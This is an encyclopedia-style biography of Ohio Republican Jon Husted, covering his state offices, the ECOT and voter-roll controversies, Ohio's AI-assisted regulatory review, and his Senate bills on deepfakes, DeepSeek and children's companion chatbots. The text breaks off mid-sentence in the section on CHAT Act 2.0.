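# Jon Husted: Ohio politician, US senator and author of bills on artificial intelligence

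## From Dayton to statewide office, 2000–2018

Jon Husted is a Republican politician from Ohio. Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to the US Senate in January 2025 to fill the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. Husted lost the special election of 3 November 2026 to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and his term ends on 15 December under an Ohio law (Raw Story, *Obscure law throws wrench into GOP’s last-ditch push before Dem takeover*, 2026). In less than two years in Washington, he wrote bills on artificial intelligence in government, chatbots that children use and the power costs of data centers. Before that, he spent most of his twenty-four years in Ohio state office working on taxes, schools and elections.

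Husted earned a bachelor's degree in education from the University of Dayton in 1989, according to the Dayton Daily News' *7 famous and influential University of Dayton alumni*, and then a master's in communication there. The University of Toledo offered him a job coaching football, which he had played at Dayton, but he chose to work on a local political campaign. According to Vote Smart, he was an assistant to Don Lucas, a commissioner of Montgomery County (the county around Dayton), from 1993 to 1997, and then vice-president for business and economic development at the Dayton Area Chamber of Commerce until 2000. In the speech published in The Highland County Press' *Sen. Husted delivers farewell speech on the Senate floor*, he recalled starting out in politics with two goals, "education and jobs".

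In 2000 Husted won a five-candidate race for an Ohio House seat that covered part of the county, taking 50 percent of the vote to 38 percent for the Democrat, Dick Church Jr. He took 64 percent in 2002 and 65 percent in 2004, and had no opponent in 2006. His colleagues had made him speaker in January 2005, after only four years in the chamber.

The speaker of the Ohio House picks the chairs and members of committees. Through the Rules and Reference Committee, which Husted chaired, the speaker also decides which committee takes up a new bill and whether the full House votes on it. The choice of committee can kill a bill. In 2016, according to Jim Siegel's 2018 article in the Columbus Dispatch, reprinted by the Ohio Coalition (2023), Senate president Keith Faber sent a bill on attendance at online schools to the Finance Committee, although the chairwoman of the Education Committee was open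 to parts of it. The bill died after a few hearings.

Husted led the passage of what was then the largest income tax cut in Ohio's history. He also backed laws that expanded school choice, the policy of using public money to educate pupils outside their district schools, at private schools or at charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run.

### ECOT

The Electronic Classroom of Tomorrow (ECOT) was an online charter school. Bill Lager founded it in 2000 and set up software and management companies that did business with it. ECOT received about $1 billion in state money before it closed, and about $200 million of that went to two of Lager's companies. Lager made $2.5 million in political donations, 92 percent of it to Republicans.

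Ohio paid ECOT for each pupil, so the school's funding depended on how attendance was proved. In 2002 the state auditor found that the school had received $1.7 million too much. The finding did not lead to stricter checks. In January 2003 the school and the state Department of Education signed a funding agreement under which teachers signed forms saying that they had "offered" instruction, and for more than a decade the school was paid whether or not pupils logged on.

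Husted did not sign that agreement. According to Siegel's article in the Ohio Coalition reprint, his role was in the related legislation. In late 2002 he wrote a major revision of Ohio's charter school law. The department wanted the bill to include rules for online schools. According to Steve Burigana, who had run the department's charter school office, ECOT objected and Republican leaders left the rules out. Husted opposed a Senate amendment that would have required online teachers to meet their pupils in person and reduced payments for households with several pupils enrolled. In 2005, as speaker, he led the effort to close the Legislative Office of Education Oversight, a research office that had recently studied spending by online schools and had issued some critical reports on charter schools. Two years later he spoke at ECOT's graduation and accepted an honorary diploma. Lager told the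 audience that without Husted, online learning in Ohio might have ended.

Stephen Dyer, a former Democratic state representative, goes further in *Husted, we have a (fraud) problem*. Dyer recalls proposing to cut online schools' funding by 70 percent because they had no buildings or buses to pay for, and writes that Husted insisted on paying them as much as ordinary schools. He attributes this to the patronage of Lager and another charter school operator, David Brennan. Dyer is a partisan source, but he was present for the events he describes.

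State reviewers began to look at ECOT's log-in records in 2016. The school could not verify about 60 percent of its reported enrollment, according to Education Week (2018). The state ordered it to repay $80 million, and it closed in the middle of a school year. In May 2018, three other Republican candidates, including DeWine, said they would give their ECOT money to charity (Kasler, 2018). Husted declined to give up the $36,000 he had received. When the Dispatch asked him about regrets, he said that when he saw what Lager had done, probably nobody in the state was "more upset about that than me."

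The donations seem the weaker part of the case against Husted, since they come to under 2 percent of what Lager gave and Siegel ties no particular vote to them. His legislative record is harder to explain away. Chad Aldis of the Fordham Institute, a group that favors school choice, made the fair defense that the wrongdoing was much harder to see at the time than after years of litigation, and that two Democratic attorneys general had not acted either. But the auditor's warning dates from the same year as Husted's charter school bill. More than once, Husted favored less checking of a publicly funded online service for children, while the bills on chatbots and children that he wrote in Washington two decades later would require more.

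### Running Ohio's elections

Husted moved to the state Senate after winning 61 percent of the vote in November 2008. Jennifer Brunner, the Democratic secretary of state, then ruled that he no longer lived in Montgomery County and could not vote there. The Supreme Court of Ohio overturned her decision 7–0, the Dayton Daily News reported in *Husted is a Montgomery County resident, high court rules*. In *State ex rel. Husted v. Brunner* (2009), the court held that he had not lost his residence in Kettering, a Dayton suburb, because of his legislative work near Columbus.

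A year later Husted won Brunner's job as secretary of state, Ohio's chief elections official. The 88 county boards of elections keep the voter rolls and run the voting. The secretary issues the directives they follow and breaks the tie when a board splits evenly, which is how the question of Husted's residency had reached Brunner. In 2010 Husted beat the Democrat Maryellen O'Shaughnessy by 54 percent to 41, a margin of about 473,000 votes. In 2014 he beat Nina Turner by 60 percent to 36, a margin of about 737,000.

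Before Husted took over, each county board could set its own early voting schedule. He set the same days and hours for the whole state, arguing that voters in every county should have the same chance to vote early. Chris Redfern, the chairman of the Ohio Democratic Party, and other Democrats objected that the change could reduce access in some areas, and Republican officials replied that the new hours gave people enough opportunity. The two positions were largely compatible, because a single schedule can treat counties equally and still make voting harder for some people in counties that had offered more hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio and other voting rights groups criticized several of Husted's election rules as restrictive and fought them in court.

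Husted also cut the office's budget by $14.5 million and eliminated about a third of its jobs. In 2015 he closed its call center for businesses and hired the Cleveland Sight Center to answer the calls. In 2016 he asked the legislature for no taxpayer money for the rest of his term because the office could run on its surplus.

### Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute

The dispute that carried Husted's name to the US Supreme Court concerned people who stop voting. Ohioans vote in the district where they live, so the state has to take people off the rolls when they move away, and many of them never tell anyone. Ohio checked the Postal Service's change-of-address records, which nobody objected to. It also had a second method, the Supplemental Process, which it had used since 1994, long before Husted took office. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018) sets out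 how it worked:

1. A county board looked for registered voters with no "voter activity" for two years. Voting in any election counted as activity, local ones included, and so did signing a petition or updating an address with certain state agencies.
2. The board mailed each of them a notice with a prepaid card, asking whether they still lived at the same address.
3. To stay on the rolls, a voter could send back the card, confirm the address online, or vote in any election during the next four years.
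4. If the voter did none of these things for four years, a period that had to include two federal general elections, the board presumed that the voter had moved and removed the name.

For example, a woman who never moves might vote in November 2008, then lose interest and skip every election in 2009 and 2010. In the summer of 2011 the board mails her the card, which she throws away with the advertising. She is still registered at this point, and remains so if she votes in November 2012 or even on a school levy in 2013. If she skips 2012 and 2014 as well, the board can remove her from the rolls in the summer of 2015, and she may not find out until she next tries to vote.

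Time reported a similar case, that of Larry Harmon, a software engineer who went to vote in 2015 and found that he was off the list. Ohio had sent him a notice, but he said he never got it. He sued together with the A. Philip Randolph Institute and the Northeast Ohio Coalition for the Homeless. A federal district judge sided with Husted in June 2016, and a divided appeals court reversed that ruling in September. The federal government changed sides during the case. The ACLU of Ohio's case file, *A. Philip Randolph Institute, et al v. Husted*, lists a Justice Department brief for the challengers in July 2016, but under a new administration the solicitor general argued on Husted's side at the Supreme Court in January 2018. Sherrod Brown, then Ohio's senior senator, also filed a brief.

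The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 forbids any program that removes people from the rolls "by reason of the person's failure to vote", but it also lets a state remove someone as having moved if that person ignores a mailed card and then fails to vote through two federal general elections. In 2002 Congress added that no state may remove a voter "solely" for not voting. Ohio used nonvoting both to decide who got a card and to decide who came off the rolls, which raised the question of whether it was removing people by reason of their failure to vote.

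On 11 June 2018 five justices ruled that Ohio's procedure did not violate the ban on removing voters for not voting. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that if the ban covered every removal in which nonvoting played a necessary part, it would also outlaw the card procedure that Congress had written into the same act. He concluded that the ban applied only to removals based solely on nonvoting, whereas Ohio always required an unreturned card as well. He also found that the act set no standard for how much evidence of a move states needed before mailing a card. Whether two years of not voting was a good sign of moving was, in his view, a question for Congress and the Ohio legislature. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the challengers' reading would raise constitutional doubts, because states have the power to set and check voters' qualifications.

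Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the act required a state to have some real reason to think that a person had moved, such as a postal record, before it sent a card to confirm the move. In his view, Ohio had skipped that first step, because its only reason for suspicion was the person's failure to vote, which the act barred it from using. He thought an unreturned card added no evidence, since most people do not send such cards back whether they have moved or not.

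Breyer cited figures from the trial record. In 2012 Ohio mailed about 1.5 million notices, to nearly a fifth of its registered voters. About 60,000 people wrote back that they had moved and about 235,000 that they had not; more than a million did not answer. (State of Elections (2019), an election-law blog, puts the response rate at 4 percent, but that counts only the people who had moved. Counting everyone who replied, it is about 20 percent.) So about four in five of those who replied had not moved. The ratio may not hold for those who did not answer, because people who have stayed put and want to vote have the most reason to reply. Breyer's other comparison is stronger. The people who did not answer were about 13 percent of Ohio's voters, while about 4 percent of Americans leave their county in a year. Doubling that figure to cover the voters' two years of inactivity gives about 8 percent,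 still well short of 13. Ohio was very probably sending removal notices to large numbers of people who had not moved. Alito dismissed the numbers as "cobbled-together", but his argument did not depend on their being wrong.

Critics said the burden fell unevenly. In a separate dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited an investigation in Hamilton County, which found that 10 percent of voters in mostly Black neighborhoods of downtown Cincinnati had been removed for inactivity since 2012, compared with 4 percent in a mostly white suburb. The comparison came from an advocacy brief, covers a few neighborhoods, and doesn't show how many of the removed voters had moved, which matters in places where many people rent. The Constitutional Accountability Center accused the conservative justices of trying to make voting as hard as possible for disadvantaged people. SCOTUSblog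 expected that more states might adopt laws like Ohio's.

Husted usually answered complaints about his election rules by saying he wanted to make it "easy to vote and hard to cheat". In court, the state's lawyer gave a narrower answer to the point about race, saying that unequal effects had no bearing on the case because the challengers had not brought a discrimination claim. Alito agreed, adding that nobody had shown any intent to discriminate. Husted did simplify the notice during the lawsuit, so that voters could confirm an address by signing and mailing back the form, without the extensive personal details the old version had required.

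By the time he won the case, Husted had already given up running for governor. He had opened his campaign in 2017 at his old university and told the crowd that he had learned how to win there, according to the Journal-News' *In campaign launch, Jon Husted says he ‘learned how to win’*. That November he dropped out of the Republican primary and joined DeWine's ticket as the candidate for lieutenant governor.

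## Lieutenant governor and promoter of AI in Ohio, 2019–2025

Husted settled for an office with few fixed duties when he joined DeWine's ticket, as Ohio's lieutenant governor mostly does what the governor assigns. After they took office in January 2019, DeWine put Husted in charge of worker training programs and InnovateOhio, a new office meant to use technology to improve state services. Husted also took over the Common Sense Initiative, the state's office for regulatory reform.

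That office had already existed since 2011, according to Business Journal Daily's *Ohio CSI Releases Report on Regulation Reform*, and in 2018, under Husted's predecessor Mary Taylor, it reviewed 2,195 rules that affected businesses and amended about half of them. An agency that wants to add or change a rule writes an analysis of how it will affect businesses and invites comments. The initiative's staff then judge whether the rule's purpose justifies the burden and send the agency a recommendation. Husted found a backlog of unreviewed rules and cleared it in his first hundred days. But the staff still reviewed rules only when agencies filed them, and nobody was responsible for reviewing all the existing ones.

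### RegExplorer

On 13 February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Husted's office announced that the initiative would use AI to compare and sort the state's rules, in a press release titled *Lt. Gov. Husted Launches AI Tool to Analyze Ohio Regulations*. The consulting firm Deloitte had made the tool, RegExplorer. The Galion Inquirer reported that the state was spending up to $1.2 million on the project, with money from a bill that legislators had already passed.

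The argument for it was the length of the rules. *A Snapshot of Ohio Regulation in 2018*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, counted 15.2 million words in the state's online regulations and estimated that reading them would take 21 weeks. Ohio officials later put the total at 17.4 million.

The annual report of the Common Sense Initiative for 2020 and a favorable article from a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024), describe how the work went:

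1. The software takes in the Ohio Revised Code, which contains the state's laws, and the Ohio Administrative Code, which contains its regulations, and puts both into a standard form.
2. Staff enter prompts for what they want to find, such as duplicate passages or rules that make people appear in person.
3. The software sorts the text, links similar passages and flags candidates.
4. A small team in the lieutenant governor's office reads the flagged rules and sends recommendations to specialists at the agency that wrote them.
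5. The agency amends or repeals the rule. If a law requires the rule, legislators have to change the law first.

The State Racing Commission, for instance, found a rule that still listed the telegraph as a means of communication, and proposed replacing it with something newer. In another early search, staff took about 62 terms used in regulating broadband and found 303 definitions across the rules and laws of 25 agencies, including 16 for "public utility" alone. The initiative conceded that there could be technical reasons for some of the differences, which is why the fourth step matters. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the state needs all the definitions the software finds. Husted told Donaldson (2024), for *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code*, that the tool was like an advanced grammar checker, which is about right. He later modeled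 a federal bill on the procedure.

### Five million words

In January 2023 Husted proposed removing 5 million of the 17.4 million words in Ohio's regulations, or more than 20,000 pages, WYSO reported in *Proposal would eliminate one-third of Ohio's code for rules and regulations* (2023). Most of those words were in a few large sets of rules. Rules for public universities and community colleges accounted for 2.3 million because, according to Husted, only Ohio made each school adopt all its policies as state regulations. Procedures for individual lottery games accounted for as much as 1.7 million, including more than 240 rules for discontinued games. The building, mechanical and plumbing codes copied national codes word for word. The state's Board of Building Standards cut nearly 610,000 words from them by setting out mainly where Ohio differs from the national text, according to The Ohio Star's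 *Gov DeWine and Lt Gov Husted Announce Cutting Bureaucratic Language* (2023).

Those blocks total about 4.6 million words, over nine-tenths of the target, but removing them changes little of what anyone in Ohio has to do. Builders must still follow the national code that Ohio has adopted, and universities keep their policies. Removing the blocks makes it easier for people to find the rules that apply to them, which is useful, especially for small firms without a lawyer, but it is much less than lifting a third of the state's regulation.

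Husted told Axios, for *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), that he literally could not have done the work without AI. His claim is more plausible for the telegraph rule and the scattered requirements for paper forms and in-person visits than for the big blocks, such as the rules for discontinued lottery games. Lottery officials presumably knew which games had ended and could have identified those rules without AI.

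Husted gave different figures at different times for how many words Ohio had removed. In an interview for OhioX's *Ohio's AI Opportunity*, which probably dates from 2023 because he spoke of the new state budget, he said that his staff had used the tool to "identify" about 5 million unnecessary words. His office told Axios that the state had eliminated 2.2 million by the end of 2023. A year later, Donaldson still reported just over two million. In a talk about his plans for 2025, transcribed automatically in PolitiQuote's *Jon Husted*, he said that the state had eliminated 2.2 million words and 900 regulations, and that he hoped to reach 5 million words.

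After moving to Washington, Husted wrote in a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI Can Be a Force for Deregulation*, that Ohio was "on track" to cut its code by about a third. But in a television interview as senator, also on PolitiQuote, he said he had used AI "to eliminate 5 million words", and his Senate office's biography credits him with using it to "remove" that many.

The best-supported figure for his time in state office is 2.2 million words cut, about 13 percent of the code and less than half of the 5 million he later claimed. In December 2024 he told Donaldson that the code ran to something like 15 million words, which fits this figure well, since cutting 2.2 million from 17.4 million leaves 15.2 million. Even 2.2 million may be too high. The Foundation for American Innovation, writing in support of Husted that same month, described about 2 million words as "identified" and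 only the 600,000 from the building codes as eliminated. Agencies may have cut more after he left, but that would not mean he had already cut 5 million.

Husted wrote that correcting outdated provisions would save 58,000 hours of state employees' time and $44 million over ten years. Both figures are the state's own projections, and he presented them as estimates. Over ten years, 58,000 hours is the work of about three full-time employees. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth roughly $3 million, so nearly all of the $44 million would have to come from other savings, perhaps on postage and paper.

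A second target makes the results harder to judge. A 2022 law told 28 agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30 percent by June 2025, and all but two did so, according to the Ohio House's *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation presented the 5 million words as a result of that law. But the law identified restrictions by words such as "shall" and "must", so an agency could in principle lower its count by rephrasing a sentence. In 2025 legislators tried to make agencies report how many restrictions they had eliminated and how often they had merely removed or replaced such words. DeWine vetoed the requirement, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Husted had left by then, but the reports would have helped show what the whole campaign achieved.

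### AI, schools and jobs

When interest in AI grew quickly, Husted could talk about RegExplorer. He and OhioX, a technology group, held forums on AI in Cleveland and Cincinnati. In a keynote speech on AI, he predicted that Ohio would be "the home to AI, at least in the Midwest", according to PolitiQuote's transcript. He cited Intel's plan to make chips there and the billions that companies were investing in data centers, which house the computers that run online services, including AI.

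In the OhioX interview, Husted said that every new technology brings good and bad changes, but that societies have come to dominate or submit depending on how well they adopted each one, from weapons and steel to medicine and energy. He argued that Ohio therefore had to lead. Asked for the state's long-term vision, he said that many of the policy questions were still being sorted out. He proposed no rules for AI companies. He told Axios that he wanted to use AI for more than deleting text, and would like residents to be able to ask a state AI tool about Ohio's laws and get answers in plain English.

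Husted thought teachers should work out together how to use AI well in schools, because children would encounter it as soon as they left the school building and would work with it as adults. He cited Khanmigo, an AI tutor whose launch Intel was helping to fund, as a sign of what technology companies would expect from future employees.

Husted responded to the fear that AI would take people's jobs by promoting training. Under TechCred, a state program, employers apply for funding and the state repays them up to $2,000 for each technology credential a worker earns, at no cost to the worker. This suits firms that want to retrain their staff. It does less for people whose employers have decided to replace them, although individuals could also earn free credentials from approved training providers through a companion program, IMAP. Husted also argued that the state's own use of AI had put nobody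 out of work. "This is work that nobody was doing," he said of the regulatory review. That was a fair point about RegExplorer, which the state used to read 17 million words of neglected regulations, but most employers buy AI for other purposes.

### Intel and the data centers

In January 2022 Intel announced that it would spend $20 billion on two chip factories in Licking County, east of Columbus. A photograph published by WOSU (2024) shows Husted at the announcement. According to his Senate biography, he helped bring the company to Ohio.

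Husted had been welcoming data centers since his first weeks as lieutenant governor. Sivaraman, in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*, describes Husted's role in several billion-dollar projects as pivotal. In February 2019 Google announced a $600 million data center in New Albany, near Columbus, and Husted said that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". In June 2023 he promoted a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon, this time naming AI as one of the uses for the computers. A year later Google added $2.3 billion to its investment, and he called data centers essential to people's digital lives.

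Companies had a tax reason to build in Ohio, which exempts new equipment for large data centers from sales tax. The saving is large because a data center's main contents are computers. Google's 2019 project reportedly got a break worth $43.5 million over 15 years. Legislators passed the exemption in 2011 and widened it in 2017. Husted was secretary of state in both years and had no vote in the legislature. Amazon had won state tax incentives for a data center in 2014 and Meta in 2017, so companies were already coming before he began to recruit them.

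Husted backed tax breaks for particular projects and promoted Ohio to the companies. Sivaraman cites reporting by Signal Ohio, a news organization, that the state gave up $1.6 billion in tax on data centers in 2025, more than 11 times what it had expected. DeWine has since paused new applications for the exemption. Husted was not responsible for all of the lost revenue, since he had no say in the state's tax code after January 2025. But he had encouraged companies to build in Ohio for six years, and the exemption costs the state more as more companies use it. His opponents emphasized this in the 2026 campaign.

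### The FirstEnergy case

Husted's years as lieutenant governor overlapped with the largest corruption case in Ohio's history. FirstEnergy, a power company based in Akron, funded a $60 million bribery scheme behind House Bill 6, a 2019 law that bailed out two nuclear plants. In 2017, while Husted was running for governor, the company had given $1 million marked "Husted campaign" to Freedom Frontier, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. A spokesperson for Husted said his campaign never received the money. FirstEnergy also gave $2.5 million to another such group, which supported DeWine and Husted in 2018. After they won, the two men had dinner with Chuck Jones, the company's chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its top lobbyist. Prosecutors later accused Jones and Dowling of paying a $4.3 million bribe to Sam Randazzo, whom DeWine appointed as the state's chief utility regulator.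 Husted, who was never charged, testified remotely for the defense at their trial in 2026. He said the executives were still pushing for someone else to get the job when the payment was made, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). The judge declared a mistrial in March after the jury deliberated for nine days without agreeing, and a grand jury indicted both executives again in June.

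### Parental consent for social media

The state budget that DeWine signed in July 2023 cleared the way for deleting the old lottery rules. It also added new rules for technology companies through the Social Media Parental Notification Act, which Husted promoted. The act requires social media and gaming apps to get a parent's permission before a child under 16 can use them. Companies must also give parents their privacy guidelines, so that families know what content the company would censor or moderate on the child's profile. Husted argued that social media was "intentionally addictive" and harmed children, according to ABC News in *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026).

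A company must find out which of its users are under 16 before it can ask their parents, so Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026) describes the law as requiring age verification for everyone, including adults. Husted returned to age verification as a senator in the CHAT Act, his bill on chatbots and children.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, TikTok and Snapchat, sued in 2024, arguing that the law was vague, covered too much and restricted free speech. A federal judge blocked Ohio from enforcing it. On 18 June 2026 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, sided with Ohio, two to one. Judge Eric Clay wrote that the law was aimed at children agreeing, unsupervised, to the terms of platforms that harm them, and that asking for a parent's consent was a "marginal burden". His reasoning addresses the burden on a fifteen-year-old more directly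 than the burden on an adult who has to prove her age before she can read or post.

The ruling required the lower court to lift its block, but on 17 August the appeals court said that Ohio could not enforce the law yet, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026). DeWine had signed the law more than three years earlier.

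## Appointment to the Senate and the bills on AI, 2025–2026

Husted was planning a second run for governor when JD Vance resigned from the Senate on 10 January 2025. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Filling vacancy in United States Senate*, the governor appoints someone to an empty seat. The appointee serves until the 15 December after the next regular state election held more than 180 days after the vacancy. Voters elect someone to serve the rest of the term at that election. To keep the seat, Governor DeWine's appointee would have to win in November 2026 and again in 2028.

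Husted told WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, that he had not intended to take the job until DeWine asked him to consult his family and consider it. He was reluctant but had not refused a formal offer, since he also said that DeWine made the official offer only the day before announcing it, according to Kreemer in *Husted, former Dayton-area lawmaker, sworn into U.S. Senate*.

Before his appointment to the Senate, Husted had been preparing to run for governor in 2026. He had joined DeWine's ticket in 2017 with what Signal Ohio describes as a tacit promise that DeWine would help him win the office. He had DeWine's backing and had raised twice as much money as his likely primary rival, Attorney General Dave Yost, according to WOSU's *DeWine appoints Ohio's Lt. Gov. Husted to succeed VP-elect Vance* (2025). Then Vivek Ramaswamy, a billionaire ally of Donald Trump, began preparing to run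 too, and a source told Signal Ohio that Husted would have had a hard time winning the primary. *Husted's 'improbable' post* (2025), a column by David Skolnick, calls the Senate appointment "the bird in the hand", which seems right. Husted told CNN (2025) that he had switched his mind "probably 100 times".

DeWine announced his choice on 17 January. Husted took the oath on 21 January, and the Congressional Record's *Administration of Oaths of Office* (2025) shows that Vice President Vance administered it.

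Husted joined four committees: Health, Education, Labor and Pensions; Small Business and Entrepreneurship; Environment and Public Works; and the Special Committee on Aging. In March 2026 he also joined the Appropriations Committee, which allocates federal spending, according to Roll Call's *Husted named to succeed Mullin on Senate Appropriations panel* (2026).

Husted's AI bills had little to do with his committee assignments. The Senate refers each new bill to a committee that covers its subject, and most bills go no further. The DeepSeek ban and his bill on federal regulations went to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, his bill on deepfake fraud to Banking, and the CHAT Act to Commerce. He sat on none of the three, so he had no vote on whether the bills left committee. The fraud bill comes closest to his committee work, since he presented it as protection for seniors and small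 business owners.

His work in Ohio better explains the bills. The bill on regulations copied RegExplorer, and the CHAT Act brought back the parental consent and age checks of the 2023 social media law. On the day of his appointment, he said his priorities would not differ much from those he had as lieutenant governor and singled out new technologies, according to WCPO's *Governor DeWine picks Lt. Gov. Jon Husted to fill Senate seat*.

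### Regulations, deepfakes and DeepSeek

Husted introduced S. 1110 on 25 March 2025 with two other Republicans, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The U.S. Senate's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2025) would work like this:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the White House budget office would use AI to look for redundant or outdated federal regulations. The software would have to meet federal standards for accuracy, transparency, accountability and national security risk.
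2. Each flagged regulation would go immediately to the agency that wrote it.
3. Agency staff would have 30 days to decide whether it really was redundant or outdated. Their decision would be final, and the agency would publish a short explanation.
4. The agency would then have 30 days to remove a redundant regulation, or to update or remove an outdated one.

The third step keeps the human judgment that Ohio's procedure relied on, and Sen. Jon Husted's office stressed that the tool would not cut rules automatically. The deadlines are new. Ohio's review took years, and the federal code, at more than 180,000 pages, is far longer than Ohio's. An agency that received several hundred flagged rules at once would have a month to study them all.

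The bill would also let agencies change a regulation without the usual steps of publishing a proposal and taking public comments. This does little harm when a rule duplicates another, but it is riskier for outdated rules, because an agency could rewrite their substance without hearing from the people they affect. The bill does limit "outdated" rules to those that newer laws, technology or regulations have made inapplicable or unenforceable. That limit also means the bill would do less than Husted's office suggested when it promised a faster way to undo "burdensome" regulations, since a burdensome rule may be neither redundant nor outdated.

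His next bill dealt with deepfakes, the fake voices and images that criminals make with AI to impersonate people. Husted introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025) on 18 June 2025 with Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. One worry behind it was that many banks let customers identify themselves by voice, which scammers can now copy from a social media video. The bill would set up a task force of seven financial agencies, led by the Treasury, to report to Congress within a year on how banks protect customers and what new laws might help. AARP (2025), which lobbies for older Americans, endorsed the bill as a "crucial step". The bill is modest, since it would require nothing of banks or AI companies.

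Husted cosponsored the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, had introduced on 27 February. The bill would prohibit federal agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model and chatbot. In *Bipartisan push needed to protect government devices from China's DeepSeek*, Husted and Rosen (2025) argued that DeepSeek could send users' data to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States had already barred. They also accused it of spreading Chinese propaganda and said it might have copied OpenAI's work. They cited the 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices as a precedent.

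Data security is a good reason to ban DeepSeek from government computers, since a federal employee might paste something sensitive into the chatbot. The alleged copying is a poor reason, because the ban would hardly affect DeepSeek's business. The concern about data also doesn't apply if an agency downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own machines. Husted and other lawmakers addressed that case in an August 2025 letter asking for an evaluation of possible backdoors in Chinese open models (Sen. Jon Husted's office, 2025).

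### The vote on state AI laws

That summer Republicans put a ten-year pause on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Ohio legislators from both parties wrote to Husted and Ohio's other senator, Bernie Moreno, urging them to reject it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley, House Tech Celebrate Removal of Federal Ban* (2025). Blackburn, who feared the pause would weaken state laws protecting children online, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed, Inside Privacy reported. Before dawn on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) recorded Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only no, so Husted voted to remove it.

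He does not appear to have given a reason for his vote. The result was so lopsided that his vote is weak evidence of his convictions, but it fits what he had said before. In his WCPO interview, he called the states "laboratories of innovation" and said he wanted to move many federal responsibilities to them.

### The CHAT Act

On 4 September 2025 Husted introduced the CHAT Act, the first of his bills that would put duties on AI companies. By then 72 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in *Breaking Down The CHAT Act* (Sparzynski and Frei, 2025).

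The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning software that "exists for the primary purpose of simulating" friendship, companionship, therapy or other emotional or interpersonal interaction. Every user would need an account, and the company would have to check every user's age. The bill defines a minor as anyone under 18.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Toledo already talks to a companion chatbot every evening when the act takes effect, a year after becoming law. That day the company freezes her account. To get it back, she must provide age information that the company can verify with a commercially available method. The act does not specify the method, so she might have to scan an identity document or let software estimate her age from her face. Once the company knows she is a minor, it must link her account to a parent's account, verify that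 account too and get the parent's consent. If the chatbot engages in sexually explicit conversation, the company must block her from using it even if her parents consent.

Once the child regains access, the company shows her a pop-up at the start of each conversation, and at least once an hour after that, stating that she is not talking to a human. The company monitors what she writes. If she mentions suicide or self-harm, it shows her and her parent contact details for the national suicide prevention lifeline. It also immediately tells the parent about the conversation, and the act makes no exception if the parent is the cause of her distress.

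The FTC could treat a breach of any of these rules as an unfair or deceptive business practice and seek penalties. Ohio's attorney general could also sue the company for damages or to stop the violation, but not while the FTC was pursuing its own case over the same violation. If the girl had passed the age check with her older sister's driver's license, the company could use the act's safe harbor to avoid liability. It would have to show that it had relied in good faith on the age information she gave, followed the FTC's guidance and met accepted industry standards for age checks.

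Husted's press release, *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025), overstated what the bill would do. The release said chatbots would show the lifeline's details if "any user" discussed suicide, but the bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses, so an adult in crisis might not see them. The release also said the hourly notice would state that all the chatbot's characters are AI-generated, but the bill requires only a notice that the user is not talking to a human. Finally, the release said state attorneys general would be required to enforce the bill, which only allows them to do so.

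Critics objected first to the age checks. In September 2025 a coalition of free-market and digital rights groups warned that children would have to give government IDs or biometric data to companies that might misuse them. Parents would also have to prove that they were the child's guardians. Sparzynski and Frei point to a breach at Discord, a chat service, that exposed ID photos it had collected for age checks, and to a leak of 400,000 people's intimate conversations on two AI companion apps. A breach at a company that held both kinds of data could reveal users' names along with their conversations.

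The privacy objection is sound, although the CHAT Act partly answers it. The bill would limit companies to the age data they strictly need and require them to keep it confidential. But they could still store some of it as proof of compliance, and hackers could steal it despite the confidentiality requirement. Adults would face this risk too, as they would under Ohio's social media law.

The second objection was that the definition was too broad. The Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act* argued that it would cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, video game characters and the practice partner in Duolingo, a language-learning app. But the paper quoted the definition only from the word "simulating" onward, leaving out "primary purpose". Most of its examples don't meet the full definition. Duolingo's chatbot is meant to teach languages, and people mostly use ChatGPT to get answers and do work, however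 friendly it sounds.

Sparzynski and Frei make a more careful version of the argument, which takes account of the chatbot's main purpose. They write that people increasingly use general assistants for companionship and that nearly every chatbot imitates a person to some degree. A regulator might stretch the definition to cover general assistants. On its most natural reading, though, the act is too narrow. A lonely teenager who confides in a general assistant would get none of the protections the act would provide if they told the same things to a companion app.

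Sparzynski and Frei also expected First Amendment challenges to both the limits on sexual conversation and the required notices. Because the act would not override state laws, companies could face different rules in different states.

### CHAT Act 2.0

Husted introduced a revised bill, S. 5154, on 28 July 2026 with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026) sorts chatbots into three tiers, with these rules for minors:

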